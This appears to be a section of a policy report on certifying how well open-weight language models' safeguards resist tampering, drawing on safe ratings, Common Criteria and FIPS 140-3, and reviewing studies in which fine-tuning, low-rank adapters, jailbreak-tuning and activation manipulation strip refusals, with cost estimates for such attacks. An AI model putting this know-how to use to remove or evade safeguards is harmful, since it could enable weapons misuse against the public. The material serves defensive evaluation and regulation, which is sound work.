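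| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 million |

RAND combined money, staff, skill and existing equipment into one scale, while acknowledging that this simplifies how attackers differ. A single scale suits a durability gate quite well, because one label sets several parts of the attacker's budget at once. The outside attackers that the EU code describes are close to OC3 on RAND's scale.

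RAND's attacker classes describe people who steal weights, but an open model's weights are already public. An intelligence agency's ability to intercept communications or recruit an insider does not help with fine-tuning. The useful specialists are machine-learning engineers and, for a biological weapon, biologists. Anyone who applies these classes to open models should keep the budgets and rewrite the descriptions of the attackers.

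RAND also warns against using the full cost of an attack to judge what an attacker can do. States build tools once and use them many times, so later attacks cost them far less than the first. With open weights, the same is true for amateurs, because they can download tools that someone else has paid for.

### The cost of training from scratch

Making a safeguard more durable stops helping once removing it takes more resources than training an equivalent model without it. Henderson and colleagues hoped for this outcome, in which attackers would rather start from scratch. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) formalizes the idea for simple linear models. Under its condition, the protected model gives an attacker no head start, because the harmful task is harder to learn from the model's internal features than from the raw data.

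The ceiling is low for *Deep Ignorance*. Training 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 15,800 H100 hours, which would cost about $43,000 at $2.74 an hour. This is around 1,800 times as much computing as one of the fine-tuning attacks, so safeguards have a lot of room to improve before they reach the ceiling. But $43,000 is less than a twentieth of the OC3 budget, so no safeguard on a model of that size could do much to hold back an OC3 attacker, who could train another one.

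The ceiling is higher for larger models. At the same price, the computing needed to train a model with 49 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens would cost about $11 million. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars in total. Durability could therefore be worth most for the most capable models. However, *Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model, so it can't show whether safeguards also become more expensive to remove as models grow.

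The cost of computing is only a rough guide to the ceiling. Staff and failed attempts would raise the real cost, but an attacker doesn't need everything the original model can do, and a narrower model might be cheaper to train. If someone else has released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, the attacker can download that one instead of training a new one, and the ceiling drops to almost nothing.

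Algorithmic progress also lowers the ceiling. If the computing needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months and chip prices stayed level, the $43,000 would fall to about $1,900 in three years. An OC2 attacker who couldn't afford the project when the model was released could then afford it easily.

### What each budget would deter

The budget should reflect the resources of the best-equipped attacker who is likely to publish, rather than those of the typical misuser, because with open weights one successful attacker can supply everybody else. If someone spends $50,000 to remove a safeguard and then uploads the result, people who could never have spent that much can get it for free. People already share altered models by the thousand. Someone planning a secret attack would have good reason not to share, but a hobbyist or an opponent of AI restrictions might do it gladly.

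A gate set at $1,000 would reject any safeguard that a casual user can strip with free software. It would stop people who download a model and spend a weekend on it, unless someone more capable has already removed the safeguard for them. The published evidence hardly reaches even this budget. On the higher estimate, all four attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models together cost only $620 in computing. An OC1 attacker with a ready-made collection of documents could afford about 40 runs against a model of that size, each with different settings.

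A $10,000 budget covers a capable individual working for several weeks, long enough to adapt a known attack to a new safeguard. The money would pay for 60 full-length runs on the larger model. A safeguard that withstood this would be a substantial achievement and would probably stop most lone attackers. It would not stop a small team with outside funding, and RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the class above.

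For a model that could help a novice kill large numbers of people, $1 million is the most defensible of the five levels. It covers well-funded criminals and terrorists, as well as nearly anyone who would remove a model's safeguards to share it. It is also close to the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss. However, passing a test at this level would not show that the model was safe from governments. If an equivalent model would cost less than $1 million to train, the regulator should lower the budget to that cost, because an attacker gains nothing by spending more than that on tampering.

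The $10 million level, which matches the dollar threshold in SB 1047, covers many foreign intelligence agencies. That budget would buy about half the computing that puts a model in the EU's top class. A safeguard that held at this level might still slow these agencies down if they wanted to use a leading model, but they could train a respectable one of their own. The OC5 budget of $1 billion would buy five times the computing set as the training threshold in the American bills. An attacker with that budget could afford to build a frontier model, so no safeguard could be expected to deter them.

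Whichever level the regulator chooses, it should allow for attacks getting cheaper after release. Suppose the aim is to keep out a $10,000 attacker for three years. If hostile fine-tuning became more efficient as quickly as language-model training did up to 2023, the safeguard would have to withstand an attack of about $226,000 at release. The true rate could be much lower, and the rise in chip prices during 2026 helped defenders. But a developer can't strengthen copies that people have already downloaded, so it is better to set the budget too high than too low.

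## Lessons from the certification of safes, smartcards and cryptographic modules

A burglar with enough time and the right tools can get into any safe, so certifiers state only how much effort a safe withstood and leave the buyer to decide whether that is enough. Smartcard certifiers do much the same, and certifiers of encryption equipment use graded levels. A durability gate would need a similarly limited claim, so its drafters can borrow a good deal from these fields, but not the assumption that every new attacker has to repeat much of the work.

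### Safes rated in minutes

The American testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) rates safes by how long they resist skilled testers with particular tools. UL (2009) lists ten classes, from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. TL stands for tools, TR for torches and TX for explosives, and the number after the hyphen gives the minutes of resistance. Testers attack only the door and front face in the TL-15 and TL-30 classes, but also attack the body in classes ending in X6.

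The minutes in a safe's rating are net working time, so the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. With pauses to change tools, a five-minute test can last ten minutes or longer, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*.

Each class also specifies the tools testers may use. For TL-15, the locksmith's guide *SAFE BURGLARY RATINGS EXPLAINED* lists common hand tools, picking tools, portable electric tools, grinding points, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. For TL-30, two testers get 30 minutes and may also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The test has a clear criterion for failure, which Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* gives as opening the door or cutting a six-square-inch hole right through it.

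The testers start with an advantage over most burglars. American Security Safes says they study the drawings and engineering specifications first and have about 20 minutes to plan. They also work in ideal conditions. *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, reports that a typical burglar might need three or four times as long to break in, so it treats the rating as the minimum protection a buyer gets.

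But a rating is little evidence of resistance to attacks outside the test. Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, describes how a researcher called Plore worked out the codes of electronic locks that UL had designated "Type 1 High Security". He did this without drilling, by measuring one lock's power consumption and the timing of another's operations. A model that resists fine-tuning could likewise fail when someone edits its weights directly. A model's rating should therefore list the kinds of attack the testers tried, just as X6 in a safe's rating means that they attacked the body as well as the door.

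The European safe standard, EN 1143-1, puts time and tools into a single score. SIST's *Secure storage units* (2012), the Slovenian edition, applies to safes, cash-machine safes and strongrooms. People in the trade usually describe the score, in resistance units, like this:

resistance units = (working minutes × tool coefficient) + fixed points for the tools

Drafters should check the exact terms against the standard before copying them. A more powerful tool has a higher coefficient, so a safe scores more for each minute it resists that tool. In an invented example, a safe that holds for 8 minutes against a power tool with a coefficient of 5 and 10 fixed points scores 50 (8 × 5 + 10). A safe that holds for 50 minutes against a hand tool with a coefficient of 1 and no fixed points also scores 50. A computing budget in operations is similar, because it multiplies chip time by chip speed.

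### Attack potential

An attacker's main resource against a computer product may be skill or inside knowledge, which a rating based on minutes and tools does not measure. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of such products. Its evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), scores an attack on five factors and calls the total its attack potential, which is higher for more demanding attacks. The table leaves out some of the intermediate times.

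| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

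Evaluators look for attacks that work and score how demanding each one is. The least demanding one limits the assurance level that the product can reach, on a scale from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Points for the least demanding successful attack | Attack potential | Highest level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
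| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A developer's claim to AVA_VAN.5 fails if a 21-point attack succeeds, no matter how many other attacks the product resisted. The gate's formula works the same way.

The manual's example is a keypad that accepts codes of four to six digits, with no digit repeated. Excluding simple sequences leaves 5,026 four-digit codes. The keypad allows about 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average but no skill or special equipment. The manual gives this attack 1 point, although its table seems to give 2, one for several days' work and one for easy access. The keypad fails either way, but near a boundary a one-point disagreement could decide whether a product gets its certificate. The manual also says that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

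Evaluators also have to know about attacks that appear only in conference papers or university theses, but only from the third level up. Many attacks on model safeguards come from research papers, so a model tested at one of the lowest two levels could pass despite a published method of breaking its safeguards.

### Discovering an attack and repeating it

Evaluators using the general manual give a single score for the effort of finding an attack and carrying it out. Smartcard evaluators score the two separately, because a bank that issues millions of cards needs to know what happens after somebody posts a working script online. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the method in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft update to rules that the European Commission adopted in 2024.

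The first score, for identification, covers finding the attack and showing that it succeeds. The second, for exploitation, covers repeating it on another card. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this with full instructions from the first. They then add the two scores. Over a month's work is worth 5 points in the first phase and 8 in the second. The higher score for slow repetition makes sense for cards, since a fraud that takes a month per card won't spread far.

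One exception is relevant to open weights. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, the exploitation phase earns no points, because the instructions can include the key. Altered weights are like that key because, once someone posts them, the next person can use them without the script or the skill to run it.

ENISA also has a rule for reusable attack techniques. The time and expertise spent on developing a new kind of attack count towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators treat the development as already done. A regulator could apply the same rule to fine-tuning attacks, so that a model developer could not claim credit for the difficulty of inventing a method that researchers published two years earlier.

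Smartcard evaluators can sometimes use "open samples", special cards on which they can run their own test software and bypass some of the protections. These help them find weak spots quickly before they attack the real product. Because ordinary attackers may have no such samples, evaluators score the attack's difficulty twice. They first estimate the difficulty without a sample, then score the work they actually did and add up to 9 points for the difficulty of obtaining one. They normally use the lower total. To speed up the test, a model's tester could likewise use a copy saved before the developer added the safeguard, and then report how much it had helped.

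### Scoring a fine-tuning attack

Suppose a hypothetical model called Larch has a new safeguard against use in biology, and the developer has published the safeguard's design. A team of machine-learning engineers and biologists spends two months collecting documents, writing training software and finding settings that defeat the safeguard. An amateur who can run such software would need more than six months to do this alone, but only a few days with the team's files. The scores below use the Common Criteria factors and are illustrative judgements, not measurements of a real attack.

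| Factor | Amateur working alone | Skilled team | Amateur with the team's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 19 | 4 |

The amateur working alone scores higher than the team because the points measure how demanding the attack is, not how capable the attacker is, and the team's expertise saves a great deal of time. The team's attack scores 19 points, which puts Larch at AVA_VAN.3, one point short of AVA_VAN.4. If the team had needed a third month, the attack would have scored 22 and Larch would have reached AVA_VAN.4. Once the team publishes its files, the attack scores 4 and Larch no longer meets any level, even though its original weights haven't changed.

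The smartcard method gives a different total. The team's discovery scores 15 points: 5 for time, 7 for expertise and 3 for equipment. The amateur's repetition scores 8: 4 for time, 2 for expertise and 2 for equipment. Together they make 23, which is Enhanced-Basic on the smartcard scale. If the team also posts the altered weights, the repetition score drops to zero under the master-key rule, and the remaining 15 points are too few for any rating.

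That rule makes it very hard for open-weight models to rate well. Anyone can download as many copies as they like, so access earns no points, and knowledge earns none if the design is public. An attack that needs no bespoke equipment could then earn at most 17 points: 6 for time, 7 for expertise and 4 for equipment. That is still Basic, the lowest rating, unless the evaluators judge the attack altogether impractical. The equipment points may also be hard to get, because ENISA lists a high-end graphics card as standard equipment and lets evaluators reconsider whether equipment is bespoke if attackers can rent it.

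Copying the smartcard table unchanged would be a mistake, but adapting the factors to a new technology is normal practice. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has its own version, and EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* suggests one for systems that separate software with different security needs. For open weights, the obvious change is to drop the two factors that are nearly always zero and add one for data, which the existing factors count only indirectly, as time and expertise.

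If a gate's budget covers only the final run of an attack, the effort needed to discover the attack does not count toward tamper resistance. This is stricter than the smartcard method, and it suits open weights better because attack instructions are so easy to share.

### Levels and expiry in FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. It has four levels, which the standards agency NIST describes as increasing and "qualitative". For physical security, according to the testing laboratory atsec (2019), Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds an opaque covering and requires that tampering leave evidence. Level 3 requires the module to detect and respond to tampering with its covers and doors, and Level 4 extends this protection to an envelope around the module.

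The security levels for cryptographic modules are based on protective features rather than on how much effort a module withstood, so a buyer can't tell from a Level 3 rating how many weeks an expert would need to break the module. This makes the levels a weaker model for a durability gate than safe ratings or attack potential.

The rules on expiry are more useful. NIST announced in 2015 that it would limit validations to five years from February 2017. Modules not revalidated within that time move to a Historical List, and rule changes can also put modules there. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) explains that many modules became historical on 1 July 2022 because of new requirements for how systems agree on encryption keys. NIST had published those requirements in April 2018, which gave makers four years to prepare. NIST later set 21 September 2026 as the last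 day for using modules validated under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, in new systems.

A cryptographic module can be listed as "historical" without having been broken. NIST says federal agencies should not put historical modules into new systems, but they may keep using one after assessing the risk themselves. If NIST revokes a module's validation, nobody may use that validation to show compliance. The distinction would be just as useful for models, since the evidence for a safeguard may be old even though nobody has broken the safeguard.

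A five-year validation would probably be too long for a model. If the computing needed for hostile fine-tuning fell as quickly as it did for language-model training up to 2023, an attack would need about one-eighth as much after two years and less than one-hundredth after five. NIST also issues two-year interim validations for some modules, and that length looks more sensible.

### Where the analogy fails

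A burglar who has opened one safe still has to open the next. Electronic locks weaken this protection. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) describes a flaw in Securam Prologic locks that let researchers misuse an unlocking method meant for locksmiths. One of the researchers, Omo, said the technique needed no specialised hardware and seemed to work on almost any of these locks in the world. A thief still has to reach each safe, whereas one upload of altered model weights can supply thousands of people in different countries.

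Delay is also worth more to the owner of a safe than to the developer of a released model. A safe that holds for 30 minutes is good enough if the police arrive in 20. Common Criteria accounts for this with a factor called "window of opportunity". If an attack needs two weeks of access and regular patrols would catch the attacker before then, evaluators can treat it as impossible in that setting. Released weights can be attacked on a home computer, where there are no patrols and no alarm alerts the developer.

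Smartcard issuers can also deactivate or replace cards already in use, which a developer cannot do with a downloaded model. ENISA gives the example of cards with individual keys that the issuer deactivates within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. Even keys shared across a whole system may change every three to five years, when new cards replace the old ones.

Failed attacks also hinder an attacker less when the target is model weights rather than hardware. An attacker may destroy several smartcards before finding a method that works, and the number of cards needed adds to the score. A cryptographic module can erase its keys when it detects tampering. But if a safeguard ruins a model during fine-tuning, the attacker reloads the original file and tries again.

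A UL rating for a safe can serve as a minimum because the testers are probably better prepared than the burglar. With open weights, later attackers may have better methods than the testers had, and they can start from whatever earlier attackers published. A laboratory result for a model is therefore less reliable as a minimum, and mainly shows how well the model resisted the attacks tried at the time.

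Finally, the buyer of a safe has a direct interest in its rating. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* notes that insurers may require a TL-rated safe for certain levels of coverage. But a person who downloads a model does not bear the harm if someone else uses a copy to attack the public. Many users would choose the more useful model over the more tamper-resistant one, so a voluntary rating would create much less pressure to improve than it does for safes.

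Delay is still useful. A safeguard that takes a skilled team a year to break gives software companies time to fix flaws and public-health agencies time to prepare. ENISA also notes that attackers don't always share what they find, especially when rival criminal groups hope to profit from it. But the benefit lasts only until one capable person publishes an attack, and the developer can't predict when that will happen.

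### A sample rating label

UL's fire rating for safes closely resembles the formula for a durability gate. According to UL, the label gives the highest temperature inside the safe during the test and how long the safe stayed below that limit in extreme heat. A model's label could give the highest harmful score that the rule allows and the attack budget under which the model stayed below that score.

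The sample below is for Larch, in the case where the best attack raised its score only to 50, so the developer may publish it. The other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Larch 1.0, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files |
| Harm tested | Help with biological weapons; cyberattacks not tested |
| Result | Best attack scored 50; limit 60; score without safeguards 72 |
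| Attacker withstood | A capable professional working for several weeks, with up to 5 × 10²¹ operations per attack and a ready-made document collection |
| Attacks tried | Full fine-tuning, adapters, direct editing of weights, disturbance of internal signals |
| Known gap | Does not cover an attacker who puts the dangerous information in the prompt |
| Testers' knowledge | Full design, plus a copy saved before the developer added the safeguard |
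| Ordinary usefulness | 95 per cent of the unprotected model's score; minimum 90 |
| Test date and expiry | December 2026; December 2028 |
| Status | Current |

The label names an attacker and the tools that attacker had, rather than calling Larch secure, so a reader can see who might do better. The two-month team in the scoring example had more people, more kinds of expertise and more time than that attacker, so its success would not make the label false. But the label would be of little use to the public once the team had posted its altered weights.

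The label should state how much the testers knew about the safeguard, because the same score is weaker evidence of tamper resistance if they had to guess how the safeguard worked. A developer worried that publishing the design would help attackers could give some details only to the testers, but it should not rely on that secrecy for long, since attackers can study the weights for as long as they like.

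The status line should read "current", "historical" or "broken". "Historical" would mean that the evidence was too old to support a new release with the same safeguard. "Broken" would mean that someone had defeated the safeguard within the stated budget, and the regulator should apply this status as soon as it confirms the attack, even before the expiry date. Neither status would remove copies of Larch that people had already downloaded, but either could stop the developer from using the old result to justify its next model and warn businesses that had relied on the safeguard.

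The fingerprint ties the label to one exact set of files. If someone fine-tunes Larch and uploads the result, the new fingerprint will not match, and a hosting site can refuse to show the label beside it. Harmless changes would also alter the fingerprint, so a hospital that adapted Larch to write medical notes would have an unlabelled model until somebody tested it again.

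## Running the test and what independent tests have found

Outside researchers who repeated developers' durability tests, often with only small changes, have broken most of the safeguards they tried. Developers had added nearly all of these safeguards to finished models. Filtering the training data has held up better so far, although a preprint of October 2026 disputes how much of its durability comes from the missing knowledge.

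### A test protocol

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give a checklist for avoiding the mistakes they found in earlier tests. Together with later work, it suggests this order for a test:

1. Fix the claim before anyone attacks the model. The developer names the harm, the kinds of tampering and the attack budget. A claim that covers all fine-tuning obliges the testers to search the whole range of settings, so a developer who can't support that should claim less.
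2. Give the testers the full design of the safeguard, including its code and training data. Attackers can study published weights for years, while a tester may have a few weeks.
3. Run every attack on an unprotected copy too, with widely used software. If an attack fails there as well, its failure against the protected model is no evidence for the safeguard.
4. Vary the attack data, the training algorithm and the learning rate, try both full fine-tuning and adapters, and repeat each attack with several random seeds.
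5. Measure the model at intervals until the budget runs out. *A Few Steps Further* borrows a rule from older research on attacking machine-learning systems, which is to check that doubling the attacker's effort doesn't increase success.
6. Try tampering that needs no fine-tuning.
7. Measure what the model can do as well as whether it refuses. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), for instance, scores a stripped model on accuracy, compliance and the quality of its text.
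8. Report the worst result, along with the number and variety of attacks tried.

The fourth step can take many runs. Testing every combination of four data sets, five learning rates, two fine-tuning methods and five seeds would take 200. A long attack on a model with 49 billion active weights costs an estimated $168 in computing, so 200 of them would cost $33,600. A regulator could easily afford that, but a university group might not be able to.

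The sixth step matters because developers have built many recent safeguards specifically against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can instead manipulate its prompts or internal signals, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two methods of this kind raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tried the same two methods. TAR did relatively well, but the success rate against it still reached 62 per cent on one set of prompts.

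Harmful ability is the hardest thing on the list to measure. Both *TamperBench* and *A Few Steps Further* use StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it seems for the harmful request, so a fluent but wrong answer about pathogens could score well. In *TamperBench*, increases in this score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a biological gate, testers should therefore add questions with checkable answers and harmless laboratory tasks like those OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

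### How small changes reversed two results

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, re-tested TAR and a safeguard called RepNoise. They chose them because the developers of both had said clearly which attackers they meant to stop. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal signals into random noise when it handles harmful questions. Its developers reported that a protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

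For the first re-test, the team kept the developers' models, settings and code almost unchanged. They shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds. The table shows the results of this and other changes. The TAR figures are scores on hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Change | Safeguard | Original result | Result after the change |
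|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data, best of five runs for the attacker | TAR, three attacks | Two attacks failed completely; one reached about 45 per cent | All three exceeded 60 per cent |
| Shuffled data, best of five runs for the attacker | RepNoise | Harmfulness stayed low | Almost as harmful as the unprotected model at two of three learning rates |
| A gentler start to the fine-tuning | TAR | The attack sometimes failed | The attack succeeded consistently |
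| Questions in chat format, with answers read from the full text | First released TAR model, before any attack | About 25 per cent | Over 45 per cent |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples | RepNoise | Not part of the original test | The model largely went back to answering harmful questions |

The developers' published figures all fell within the range of the new runs, so the results they reported were real, but they had not repeated the attacks often enough to see the bad results. The attacks were also more reliable with standard training software from Hugging Face than with the developers' own code.

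Qi and colleagues arrived at the gentler start by studying how TAR works. They noticed that attacks on it often began with enormous changes to the weights, which probably wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. When they kept the first changes small, the model's errors fell smoothly and its biology score recovered. Some of TAR's apparent durability may therefore have come from unstable training, which a competent attacker would try to fix. This is a good reason to give testers the full design.

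The chat-format result exposed a different problem, which appeared without any tampering. The first TAR model seemed to lack the tested knowledge when software checked only which answer letter it gave the highest probability. When the model wrote out its answers and either people or another language model read them, they showed much of that knowledge. The second version of TAR fixed this weakness but was too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

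The harmless examples that undid RepNoise contained no answers to harmful questions, so the model must have kept more of its old behaviour than RepNoise's developers believed. Qi and colleagues report something similar for TAR. The TAR model's biology score largely recovered after fine-tuning on the text that TAR's developers had used to preserve its other abilities. Qi's team argues that this text should not have reintroduced anything the model had unlearned, so the knowledge may have been there all along.

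Another flaw in RepNoise's original evaluation was that about 75 per cent of its test questions also appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and to attack it. A developer could make this mistake innocently, but a test on questions already used in training can't show whether a safeguard works on new ones.

The TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average result across 28 "adversaries". Twenty used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two used low-rank adapters, the most effective attack, which largely broke the safeguard but made up one-fourteenth of the average. A release requirement that judged the model by its worst result would have rejected it on the developers' own evidence.

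Qi and colleagues tested only two safeguards, on models with seven or eight billion weights. They accept that such methods may still make attacks harder, and that later versions may work better. Broader tests since then have mostly had similar results.

### *TamperBench*: nine attacks on 21 models

*TamperBench* puts 21 models through the same attacks. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added safeguards. For each model and attack, *TamperBench* uses the most harmful result that left at least 90 per cent of the model's general ability intact.

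Every model scored above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale at least once. Six of the nine attacks train the weights on harmful material.

| Attack | Average harm score across the 21 models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| Low-rank adapters trained on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a hidden trigger | 0.79 |
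| Fine-tuning on harmful examples in other languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning combines harmful fine-tuning with the kind of prompt people use to get round refusals. The competing-objectives version was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that version would have missed the worst result on the other seven, though the averages suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is usually nearly as effective.

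The other three attacks did less damage. Disturbing the internal signals had a fairly mild effect on the models with seven or eight billion weights. The last two attacks used harmless data, as a well-meaning business might, but still made the models somewhat more willing to give harmful answers.

A ranking doesn't separate the models much. The unprotected models with seven or eight billion weights all had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct was among the highest at 0.90, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering. Extra safety training seemed to help slightly in the Qwen3 family but not in the Llama family, where the models with this training gave better answers to harmful requests once their refusals were gone.

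The model protected with TAR did best of the five protected models. Its worst score was 0.12 below the 0.88 of unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But it scored only about 0.18 on the test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The model would fail any sensible minimum standard for usefulness.

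The team also built seven defences itself and applied each to three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, but the average harm score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Four others made almost no difference on the two models for which the team gives a comparison. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

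Some defences did much better against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps, with only 2 per cent harmful examples in the data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the stronger adapter attack, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. A regulator who set a very small attack budget could therefore approve a safeguard that offers almost no protection against an ordinary attack.

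Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an adapter attack, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion weights. But the team tried only one or two attacks on the larger models. All its experiments concerned refusals, so a regulator can't use them to judge how well filtered training data would hold up.

### Why defences erode as training continues

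Even a well-run test with a short attack may miss that a safeguard would fail if the attack ran a little longer. *A Few Steps Further* traces this to how researchers design safeguards. The developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train.

The paper surveys 15 defences, 12 of them from 2025 or later. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others try to make harmful training ruin the model. All of them rest on a limited picture of the attacker. One common design trains the model's weights, θ, to make this quantity small:

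the largest value of L(θ + δ), over every change δ in the set Δ

L measures how badly the model behaves, including unsafe answers and loss of ordinary ability. The set Δ contains small disturbances to the weights or internal signals, and it has to be limited because no model could stay safe and useful under every possible change. If an attacker changes the weights enough, the total change lies outside Δ, where the training did nothing to keep the model safe.

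The other designs have similar limits. Methods like TAR simulate a short attack, but a real attack can run longer. RepNoise scrambles the harmful signals present when the developer builds the defence, but further training can create new ones. A fourth group makes the model lose ordinary abilities as it learns harmful ones, but enough training may break that link.

The researchers tested this on six defences, four models and three learning rates, which gave 72 protected runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful questions and answers, or 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness on 1,000 other questions at 21 points during each run and checked general ability with a further 600.

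All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, and in most runs it rose during the first pass through the data. After three passes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected one, so every defence had lost almost all its benefit.

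The count of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look slightly worse than they are, because it includes rises as small as 0.022. A defence called VAA kept the harm score of one model, Zephyr-7B-β, at or below 0.069 throughout, but the protected model's general score at release was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version. In some other runs, the attacker recovered harmful behaviour but the model lost useful ability. For example, Qwen3-8B protected with VAA ended with a harm score of 0.241, while its general score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255.

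Each run used one seed and the same data, so the experiment doesn't cover the variation that Qi and colleagues found. It also didn't include RepNoise's type of defence. The attacks were small. Even if each question and answer totalled 500 tokens, all three passes on a model with eight billion weights would take one H100 chip less than half an hour and cost about $1.20, at $2.74 an hour. That is far below even a $1,000 budget, so the erosion counts as a failure even if, as a supporter of a durability gate could argue, a safeguard has to last only until the attack budget runs out.

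### What 60 failed attacks can show

Suppose a safeguard does pass. The testers try 60 varied attacks, and every one fails. If each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that the result leaves open at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.05

An attacker with a 5 per cent chance on each of 50 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability:

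1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

So 60 failures in a row cannot rule out a safeguard that such an attacker would break 92 per cent of the time. The 92 per cent is an upper limit, and the real success rate could be zero. To lower that limit to 10 per cent, the testers would need about 1,420 failures in a row.

The calculation assumes that the testers and the attacker draw their attempts at random from the same pool, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Neither assumption is quite true. If the 60 attacks include many near-copies, like the 20 in the TAR paper, they provide less evidence than 60 independent attacks would. If they amounted to only ten different attacks, the upper limit on p would be 26 per cent. An attacker's tries may also resemble each other, which would make at least one success in 50 tries less likely than the formula implies.

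Skilled testers choose the attacks most likely to work, so their failed attacks are more reassuring than 60 random ones. But an attacker can learn from each failure, read papers published after the test, and try whatever the testers left out. The number of failed attacks is therefore a poor standard for passing on its own, and a certifier should look first at how varied the attacks were and how well the testers understood the safeguard.

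### The judgement that the methods are too immature

Several research teams have concluded that durable safeguards are not ready to rely on. Qi and colleagues write that there is a long way to go. *TamperBench* found that existing models and defences do not provide durable protection, and *A Few Steps Further* recommends against treating current defences as durable. The three studies evaluate the methods and neither propose nor reject a legal gate, but anyone who thinks a gate is premature can draw two strong arguments from them.

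Developers of models with dangerous abilities would have no dependable safeguard to install, and regulators would have no dependable way to tell a good safeguard from a bad one. The second problem is more dangerous, because a false pass could lead a developer to publish weights it would otherwise have withheld. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed tests can create a false sense of security and affect decisions about policy and release.

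*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that little infrastructure exists for testing models under tampering. According to an earlier version of this review, cited in *TamperBench*, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. The 2026 version names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model its researchers knew of with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab studied, might be a second, depending on whether it counts as a frontier model.

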